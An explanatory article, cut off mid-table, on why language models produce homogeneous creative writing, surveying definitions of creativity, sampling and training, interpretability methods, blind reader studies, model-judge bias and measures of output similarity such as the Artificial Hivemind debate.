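# Why AI systems are weak at some creative work, and what interpretability can explain about it

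## What counts as creative work, and how language models and interpretability work

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to draft stories, poems, jokes and lists of ideas. The drafts are fluent, but they tend to resemble one another. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes many models, and whole families of models, falling back on the same handful of ideas with small changes of phrasing. Researchers have proposed causes at several stages of building these models. Some have looked for the cause inside the trained network, a kind of study known as interpretability.

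The claim that models are "poor at creative tasks" applies only to some tasks, chiefly fiction, verse, humour and open-ended idea generation. Models also have what Albalak and colleagues call "seemingly superhuman capabilities in mathematics". Whether the claim is true also depends on who judges, because creativity "relies on human perception" (*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026).

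### New and valuable

Psychologists usually call a product creative when it is both new and valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), they agree on this so widely that they call it "the standard definition", though some writers replace "valuable" with "useful", "effective" or "appropriate". Novelty alone is not enough, and Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that "there can be original nonsense". A random string of letters, for example, may be new but have no value.

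Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, show that adding a score for originality to a score for usefulness lets one make up for a lack of the other. An aeroplane made of cinderblocks gets a respectable total for being original, and a reinvented wheel gets one for being useful. They propose multiplying the scores instead: C = U^α × O^β, where U is usefulness and O is originality, both run from 0 to 1, and the weights α and β add up to 1. With equal weights, an idea that scores 0.9 for originality and 0 for usefulness gets 0, whereas a plain average would give it 0.45.

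Whether an idea is new also depends on what it is compared with. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. Newton's calculus was creative in the personal sense whether or not Leibniz invented it first. Albalak and colleagues adopt the personal sense for language models, mostly for practical reasons. A researcher can record what a model has produced before, but can hardly check a story against everything anyone has ever written. They add that the two senses are converging for models, which are trained on a growing share of human writing.

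Philosophers dispute the standard definition more than psychologists do. Boden adds surprise as a condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop value altogether. They think an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to torture them. Berys Gaut holds that only an agent can create, so a beautiful and unique snowflake does not count. Of these conditions, agency matters most for machines. Kim and Runco allow an optional term for intention in their formula and set it to zero for anything a machine made alone, which makes the whole score zero whatever the work's quality. Most measurement work on language models therefore judges the product and leaves intention aside.

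### Quality, novelty and variety

The standard definition applies to one product at a time, but someone who asks a model for twenty story ideas also cares whether the ideas differ. So it helps to measure quality, novelty and variety separately. Quality is how well a single piece does its job. Novelty is how far a single piece departs from what is already common. Variety is how much the pieces in a set differ from each other.

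A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored 17 models on eight tasks, from story writing to coding, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.268 for quality and 0.607 for variety (which the paper calls diversity). Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, scored higher on quality (0.374) and lower on variety (0.445). Both models are old by now, and the reversal matters more than the exact scores. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a word-association task, where the more basic models scored high on novelty and lowest on whether their words fitted the cue. Weak models can look original because their answers don't fit the request. Conversely, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing, notes that a model may produce one striking answer and still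 be a weak creative partner if it cannot produce a second, different one.

Novelty is the hardest of the three to define. Quality is a property of the text, and a researcher can measure variety by comparing a model's outputs with each other, but novelty depends on what the outputs are compared with. Hou and colleagues used several points of comparison, including published writing, known solutions to a coding problem and common associations with a household object. The resulting scores often disagreed. For example, one measure of surprise in short stories correlated at −0.25 with a measure of unusual solutions in code. Calling one model "more novel" than another therefore means little unless the writer says what the outputs were compared with.

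Albalak and colleagues first discard every response that fails a threshold for quality or for distance from a reference set of ordinary answers, then measure how much the remaining responses differ from one another. Filtering first keeps gibberish from counting as variety.

Whether variety is desirable depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that a question such as "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so a model that varies its reply is making errors. In brainstorming and fiction, the problem is sameness. Researchers call similarity among outputs homogeneity, whether the outputs come from one model sampled repeatedly or from different models. Mode collapse is a narrower term for a model concentrating its probability on a few answers when many would be valid.

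### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The example model assigns a probability of 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the most likely next word is "the". The program generates a whole sonnet this way, one token at a time.

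A setting called temperature changes the odds before each draw. The network's raw output for token i is a score zᵢ, known as a logit, and the probability of the token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. If the four words above were the entire vocabulary, T = 0.5 would lift "all" from 44% to about 58% and cut "that" from 8% to about 2%, while T = 2 would bring them to about 35% and 15%. As T approaches zero the program always picks the likeliest token, and as T grows very large every token becomes equally likely.

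*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes higher temperatures as increasing creative diversity but reducing factual reliability. However, temperature is useful for controlling creativity only within a narrow range. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two other language models then ranked the answers for creativity. One ranked the 1.5 answer last on 499 prompts, and the other did so on all 500. Three human raters, all co-authors of the paper, agreed with the models on a subset of 150 prompts, and they could barely distinguish the 0.3 answers from the 0.8 answers.

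The output failed at temperature 1.5 because the probability was spread over too many tokens. Where the model was most certain of the next token, about one token covered 95% of the probability at the lower temperatures, but at 1.5 it took about 131, and the model sampled words that did not fit. The test is limited because judges were told to penalise incoherence and each prompt got only one answer per temperature. It therefore measures the creativity of single pieces and provides little evidence about variety across repeated samples.

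### The stages of training

The probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes a huge body of text. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the textbook example, the penalty is 0.82 if the true next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". Olmo 3 trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion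 tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

Everything after that is post-training, which is comparatively short. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for the earlier stages. Base-model training and post-training aren't entirely separate, though. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of base-model training, so even their base model had already seen some assistant-style text. This matters when comparing a base model with its finished version to see what post-training did.

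Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step of post-training. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, except that it is calculated only on the assistant's tokens, not the user's. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) records this exception for the earlier OLMo 2.

In preference training, raters, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In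 both methods, the preference applies to the whole answer rather than to each token. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* credits this stage with making a model "richer and more flexible", but this is a teacher's description of the stage's purpose, not a measurement of variety.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common version scores each attempt relative to its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If two of eight attempts at an equation are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This method suits mathematics and code because a program can check whether an answer is correct, whereas a joke has no answer key. Ettinger and colleagues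 extended this stage to general chat, where some other judge has to supply the score.

### Looking inside: five tools

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations represent and which ones affect the output.

A single example can illustrate all the tools. Suppose a model receives the line "The baker locked his shop and walked home late" and completes the couplet with "and found a fox asleep beside the gate". Did the network already represent "gate" at the end of the first line, or only when it reached the end of the second? Researchers have run experiments on similar rhymes.

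A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Here a researcher would collect thousands of couplets, record the activation at the end of each first line, and train the probe to guess the word that ends the second. If it guesses well on couplets it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that word, but the network may not use it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causes. For example, the activation surely carries the sound of "late", so a probe could guess "gate" from the sound alone, even if the network had no plan.

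Activation patching tests whether an activation helps cause an output. The researcher runs the model on a second line of verse, "The baker locked his shop and walked home soon", saves the activation at the end of it, and inserts that activation into the same place in the "late" run. If the couplet now ends in "moon", something in the patched activation helped decide the rhyme. The method cannot detect whatever the two runs share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching between "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is", which can locate what separates Rome from Paris but not the fact that the answer should be a city. In the couplets, it would miss whatever makes the model rhyme at all. A patch can also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, in which case its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

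In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations and observe what it writes. A direction is a fixed pattern across the list of numbers that makes up the activations, and researchers call it a feature when they associate it with a concept or behaviour. For example, they might add the average difference between the activations for lines that lead to "moon" and those for lines that lead to "gate". If the steered couplet then ends in "moon", this shows that the direction can produce that ending. The unsteered model may not rely on the same direction, because a strong enough push may work through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

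Probing and steering both require the researcher to name the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small second network that learns to express each activation x as a combination of features, only a few of which may be active at once, and then to rebuild x from them. One common version minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, z lists how active each feature is, and a larger λ forces more of them to zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists features from one such study with labels like "Rabbit" and "Something that ends in 'it'". If a "gate" feature became active at the end of the baker's first line, it would be a good lead that researchers could find without having thought of "gate" beforehand.

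It would still be only a lead, because the label is a hypothesis and the rebuilt activation is an imperfect copy. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI researchers put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods have beaten SAEs at detecting or steering towards a concept the researcher already has in mind. They argue that SAEs are useful for finding concepts nobody had listed, which seems fair given the mixed results.

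A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but instead of rebuilding an activation, it learns to produce a layer's output from its input, again using only a few features at a time. It therefore imitates a step of the computation, and researchers can chain such steps to trace a circuit. For example, a circuit might run from a feature for the sound of "late" to a feature for "gate", which then raises the probability of "beside". Even a clean trace only shows how the transcoders reach a result. The original network may compute the same result differently, and the trace omits whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Careful researchers therefore patch or suppress the "gate" feature in the original model to see whether the rhyme changes.

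## How readers, experts and automatic judges rate machine-written work

Searching a network for the cause of a weakness makes sense only if the weakness is real, and readers disagree about whether it is. In several blind tests, ordinary readers rated short machine-written stories as highly as human ones, or higher. Readers with literary training have mostly preferred the human ones, although in one experiment they preferred the machine's writing after the model was retrained on particular writers. Language models used as judges tend to favour machine prose, which matters because many benchmarks depend on them.

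### Ordinary readers

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each participant, sometimes falsely, that the author was a person or an AI. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it. This account of the design comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

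AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Both kinds of story scored better when readers believed a person had written them. AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The "new study" in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), broadcast on 2 December, is the same paper.

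In two further experiments, 905 adults each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. With hundreds of participants, 39% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, although the preprint's abstract describes the results as no better than chance. People in that experiment may have noticed a difference, liked the ChatGPT story better and so assumed that a human had written it. Participants who considered themselves experienced with AI guessed better than others, but those who considered themselves expert in literature did not.

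The main limitation is that the study used only six stories, three of them by humans. About 280 people read each one, so the averages for those stories are fairly precise, but three stories cannot represent human fiction in general. Appel, Malecki and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 100 stories from students and 100 from ChatGPT, all written to similar prompts, and giving 380 readers a story from one group or the other. They found no difference in novelty or entertainment, but ChatGPT's stories produced less transportation, the psychological term for being drawn into a story's world. A statistical analysis linked this gap to ChatGPT using fewer personal pronouns, although the researchers did not test the link by adding pronouns to the stories.

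Professional novelists are a harder comparison than students, but they have not always done better against AI. In 2025 the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog and asked readers to rate each one and guess whether a human or an AI had written it. The human authors were Lawrence himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold around 15 million books between them (Lawrence, 2025). Readers could not reliably identify the AI stories and preferred them overall, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The readers were volunteers on Lawrence's blog, and novelists rarely write stories this short.

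Readers' ratings depend on who they are told wrote a text, as well as on the text itself. *Lit bots beware*, from the University of Michigan, reports that people rate creative writing lower when they learn that AI produced some or all of it, and that the researchers' attempts to reduce this bias had little success. *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes a similar effect. Its 556 participants compared rewrites modelled on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and rated the same text significantly differently depending on the label. Blind tests are therefore a better measure of what readers think of the writing itself.

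Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Unlike blind ratings, sales also depend on covers, marketing and an author's existing readership, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the prose.

### Trained readers

The computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty led much of the early work on what experts dislike in machine fiction. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the complaints writers made in his 2024 research on writing with language models. They included repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext and symbolism, and moralistic, predictable endings. The models used then are long out of date, but the list is still useful for checking whether newer ones have the same faults.

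Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) later tested expert and ordinary readers on the same texts in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 prominent authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

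The MFA readers clearly preferred the human passages for both writing quality and closeness to the author's style. The general readers had no preference on style and leaned towards the AI passages on quality.

The paper reports these preferences as odds ratios, which make them look larger than they were. The ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is

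OR = (p / (1 − p))²

For writing quality, the MFA readers' ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. By this formula, they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, while the general readers, with a ratio of 1.82, chose it about 57% of the time. The formula also reproduces the probabilities that the paper gives for its second set of comparisons. The general readers' preference is close to the result of a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and his co-authors cite, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

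The general readers also hardly agreed with each other. On writing quality, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among MFA readers, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Individual readers may therefore have wanted very different things, even though a small majority of the thousands of judgments favored AI.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, and trained each author's model to produce the passages from the descriptions. They left out of the training data the passages that the human writers had been asked to imitate.

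Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict. MFA readers now chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, and general readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, had flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but flagged only 3% of the new ones. Before fine-tuning, the more likely Pangram rated a passage to be machine-written, the less likely MFA readers were to choose it. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and a negligible share afterwards, so clichés were only a small part of what put the experts off.

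The result suggests that the weakness lies partly in how models write by default, and that the same network can write prose that experts prefer. The evidence is not conclusive, because fine-tuning also gave the model a large amount of the author's writing to learn from. The amount seems to have mattered little, since imitations were no better for authors with more text.

The experiment is also a narrow test of creativity. The instructions supplied the events of each passage, so the experiment tested sentences and voice much more than invention. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the experiment could not measure how much a model's passages vary. Mirowski and his co-authors add that writers tend to regard imitation as a contrived task, because they are mainly trying to find their own voice.

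Experts have also tried machine writing on their own projects. Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Fabula, an app that plans a story scene by scene before writing the script, and consulted 42 writers, producers, performers and academics about it. The writing sessions used Gemini 2.5 Flash. One screenwriter called the app "terrific" at breaking an idea into workable scenes. Participants were less happy with the prose, calling it "generic", "corny" and "creative 101". Some saw a use for such writing. One playwright compared it to working with a more commercially minded collaborator, and the same screenwriter thought many people would want to watch the result.

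Comedy drew mixed reactions too. One participant got "great snappy one-liners" for a drag queen character and planned to keep one. Another said the system did not understand irony or satire at all, and a third struggled to get it to write clownish stage directions. These remarks suggest that a model can produce a good joke without being able to sustain a comic tone. However, they are only a few comments from a session with one older model, so they can't be used to rank models on humour.

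### Narrative habits

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how stories are built, rather than in clichés and stock phrases, which are easy to notice and fairly easy to edit out. They took 10,272 published short stories by humans and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each. Five models then wrote a story from every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged about 4,750 words, roughly ten times the length of those in the blind tests above.

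The researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, convert 600 stories into structured summaries and compare the six versions of each premise to find the differences. GPT-5.1 proposed questions with fixed answers, such as how often a story jumps in time. After the researchers merged duplicates, 304 questions remained, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. Human checkers agreed closely with its answers on a sample of 240.

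A classifier that used only the 257 questions unrelated to style separated human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier catches with how many of its calls are right.) Some of the largest differences were these:

| Trait | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
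| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| References to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| Narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

Several of these match the complaints from 2024. A narrator who states the theme leaves less room for subtext, and the AI stories were also more moralising and more likely to end in understanding or acceptance. Claude's stories escalated least, and 64% of GPT's used gossip to move the plot, but the five models resembled each other more than any of them resembled the human authors.

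These habits also remained after editing. The researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and redundant exposition, but the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. This limits what the fine-tuning experiment can show about storytelling, because Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their models the events in advance. A model fine-tuned on a novelist's work might write convincing sentences and still plan tidy, single-track plots.

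StoryScope measures how machine-written stories differ from human ones, not whether they are worse. Plenty of good stories have no subplots, and narrators explained the theme in about half of the human stories in the sample. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. Each prompt was inferred from a finished story and gave its premise but may have left out subplots and time jumps, so the models may have had no reason to include them. The human stories had been edited and selected for anthologies, while the models' stories were first drafts. GPT-5.1 proposed the questions because they seemed to tell the sources apart, so they are not a neutral sample of what matters in fiction.

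### Models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers ask a language model to score creative work. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compares such scores with human ones. The researchers used 100 stories that people had posted to WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, and 100 stories of 200 to 500 words by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. In 441 evaluations, 115 people scored stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, scored the same stories on the same scales. The researchers hid each story's authorship from both the people and the model.

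The people who rated the stories saw little difference between the human and AI ones. The average creativity score was 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories, a gap that chance could easily produce. The AI stories scored significantly higher only on authenticity (a genuine personal voice) and elaboration (richness of detail).

The Llama judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. The gap was widest for novelty, where the judge gave human stories 4.20 and AI stories 4.90, while people gave them 3.03 and 3.18. The paper calls this a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so the preference seems to extend to machine prose in general.

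On overall creativity, the judge's bias was arguably a smaller problem than its failure to distinguish between AI stories. It gave every AI story a 5, while the human stories averaged 4.90. That 0.10-point gap was about the same as the gap in people's ratings. A benchmark that used this judge and this scale would report a tie between the five models and could not show any improvement in their successors.

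The judge was also poor at telling good human-written stories from bad ones. The researchers compared its rankings of these stories with people's, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the judge's surprise rankings were almost unrelated to people's. The judge and the people also seem to have rated creativity by different criteria. People's creativity scores rose and fell with their scores for novelty, originality and surprise, whereas the judge's tracked its elaboration scores most closely.

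Formulas that score stories without a judge did no better. One of them, the Creativity Index, compares a story with a huge collection of web text. For each length L from 5 to 12 words, it finds the share of the story's words that are not in any run of L or more words that also appears in the collection, and adds up the eight shares. A story made up of stock phrases scores low. The index correlated only 0.07 with human ratings of creativity. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds the text, had a weak negative correlation with most of the human ratings, so if anything, people slightly preferred the more predictable stories.

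The human ratings in this study are unreliable, however. Each story received about two evaluations on average, and ratings that noisy correlate poorly with any other measure, so the judge may be somewhat better than the figures suggest. Raters could read the stories in Italian, and about 91% of them were native speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was judging a human plot in machine-written sentences, which could have hidden real differences in style.

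Evidence also suggests that a carefully built judge can handle a narrower task. For Fabula, Mirowski and colleagues wrote 63 guidelines, drawn mostly from books on storytelling, such as whether the story has a clear climax. They had a model write an argument for each possible score from 1 to 5 before choosing one. When people picked the better of two Fabula screenplays, the judge's preferences correlated with theirs at 0.83, up from 0.72 for an earlier version. But both screenplays in each pair came from the same system, so the test did not compare human with machine writing, which is where the Llama judge showed bias. The researchers also worried that a judge that penalises inconsistency might filter out the absurd or unexpected turns that experienced writers wanted.

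A claim that a model writes better than people is unreliable if another model did the scoring, because model judges are biased towards machine-written text. Model judges are more reliable for ranking models against each other, provided that the judge does not give every model full marks and that its developers have checked it against human readers on similar texts. These checks matter less for gross failures such as incoherence, which is much easier to spot than missing subtext. When Parupudi and colleagues used model judges to show that a high temperature ruins a story, human raters agreed. Benchmarks should also hide authorship, because labels swayed both the language models and the human readers in the Princeton study.

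### Why the verdicts differ

Ordinary readers and experts can both be right because they have usually been answering different questions. In the main Villanova experiment, each person read only one story, which is too few to reveal a habit. If a character's fear appears as a tightening chest, the reader has no reason to object, since 38% of the human stories in StoryScope also conveyed emotion through the body. The device becomes tiresome only with repetition, and an editor who read ten stories in a row would find it in about eight if models had written them, but in about four if people had. The need to see many stories may also explain why familiarity with AI helped the Villanova participants identify machine writing when familiarity with literature did not.

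Exposure to machine writing, rather than trained taste, may also explain part of the difference between MFA readers and general readers. Based on the numbers of pairs and raters in that experiment, each MFA reader made about 51 comparisons on average, and each general reader made about 18. The MFA readers had also written passages for the same assignments. Researchers could test this explanation by giving general readers as many machine passages as the MFA readers saw and checking whether their preference for machine writing fades.

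Length probably matters as well. A 350-word story has little room for subplots, flashbacks or slow changes in a character, so a model has few chances to fail at them. Lawrence, whose readers preferred the AI stories, expects humans would win outright with novellas of 20,000 words. He has a stake in the outcome, however, and could not find enough authors and readers to test his prediction. StoryScope offers some indirect support because its longer stories revealed structural differences, but nobody in that study rated the stories for quality.

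Readers also value different things. Clear prose and a tidy ending make a short story easy to enjoy on one reading, which many people reasonably want. MFA readers may care more about an individual voice or what a passage leaves unsaid. The experts in the Fabula sessions recognised both standards when they described the same writing as generic and commercially appealing.

None of these studies appears to cover the models of late 2026. The newest models that people rated blind, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were in the automatic evaluation study, and most of its raters were not literary specialists. The MFA readers judged models from 2024, and the Fabula writers used one from 2025. Press coverage of the Villanova study mentions only ChatGPT, without a version. Expert opinion on current models is therefore largely unknown. The best clue is that StoryScope found moralising narrators and tidy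 plots in models from early 2026, two years after writers first complained about these traits.

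## How alike machine outputs are, and how that is measured

Some habits show up only across many pieces of writing. To study them, researchers collect dozens of answers to the same request, from one model or several, and calculate how similar the answers are. Models concentrate on a few ideas, but how strongly depends on the measure and on what the researchers compare the answers with.

### Two measures of likeness

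The most common measure uses an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If two answers have vectors x and y, their cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of answers. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. Identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The measure takes little computation and works for any kind of text. However, the vectors also reflect topic, length, format and tone, so two answers can score high without sharing an idea.

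The alternative is to label the main idea in each answer, by hand or with a language model, and see how evenly the answers spread across the labels. The effective number of ideas is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i. Suppose 80% of a set of metaphors compare time to a river, 10% to a thief and 10% to a weaver. The river contributes −0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.179 to the sum, and the other two contribute 0.230 each. The total is 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. These three ideas therefore give about as much variety as 1.9 equally common ones.

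An even split between two ideas gives 2, which is almost the same figure even though the set of answers is very different, so it helps to report the share of the most common idea as well. The figure also depends on how finely the labeller divides ideas, and counting "ocean" and "river" as one idea would lower it.

The two approaches can give opposite results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and machine answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The machine answers were more alike by cosine similarity (0.535 against 0.347), yet they covered more themes. A typical machine answer mentioned four themes in 31 words, while a typical human answer mentioned one in 12. Long answers that mention many of the same themes will resemble each other even if the set as a whole covers more themes.

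Embeddings also match human judgment only moderately well. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, asked four people whether pairs of story passages contained similar events. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.50 with their answers, while GPT-4, given the same instructions as the people, reached 0.85. The test used only 20 pairs, so both figures are rough.

### The Artificial Hivemind

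The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 requests with no single right answer that users had sent to chatbots, and tested models on 100 of them. For each request, they sampled 50 answers from each model at a temperature of 1.0. Their main results cover 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

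Different models also gave similar answers. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers from all 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, they would all have come from one.

Their most prominent example was a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and reported "just two primary clusters", a dominant one around "time is a river" and a secondary one around "time is a weaver". They called the overall pattern an Artificial Hivemind and warned that repeated exposure to such answers could make people think more alike.

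Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens and, according to its inventors, increases diversity. Under min-p, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang's team concluded that preserving variety would require changes to how developers train models.

### One dominant metaphor and a tail

In September 2026, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford, challenged the original study's example, threshold and conclusion about training. The Stanford researchers collected 50 metaphors for time from each of 15 mostly newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also reanalysed 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original study's models.

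They first looked for clusters in the embeddings. The two-dimensional plot captured only about 35% of the variation among the new answers and 18% among the original ones, so it could easily hide more groups. Clustering methods that used more of the embedding nearly always found more than two groups. But the number ranged from 4 to 52 across topics and methods, and a few coarse settings found exactly two in the original data, so these counts are weak evidence of how many ideas the answers contain.

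Schaeffer and colleagues got more informative results by having Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read nearly all the answers and label what each compared time to. Of the 750 new answers, 604 (80.5%) used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. Rarer images included a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original data, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%, so there was hardly a second cluster, and it was not the weaver.

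This corrects the description but does not make the models look more varied. The effective number of images in the new answers was 6.23, but much of that variety came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Only five of the 15 models wrote such lists, and none of OpenAI's did. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.86, slightly less variety than two equally common images would give.

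A second instance of Claude relabelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. Its labels for whether a river was present matched the first labels for all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the original ones. Careless labelling is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding, although two instances of the same model could make the same mistake.

Time also turned out to be an unusually repetitive topic. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about 11 other subjects and had Claude label a sample of answers to each. These are some of the results:

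| Topic | Mean similarity within a model | Share of the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.850 | 72% | 1.57 |
| Time | 0.854 | 68% | 1.63 |
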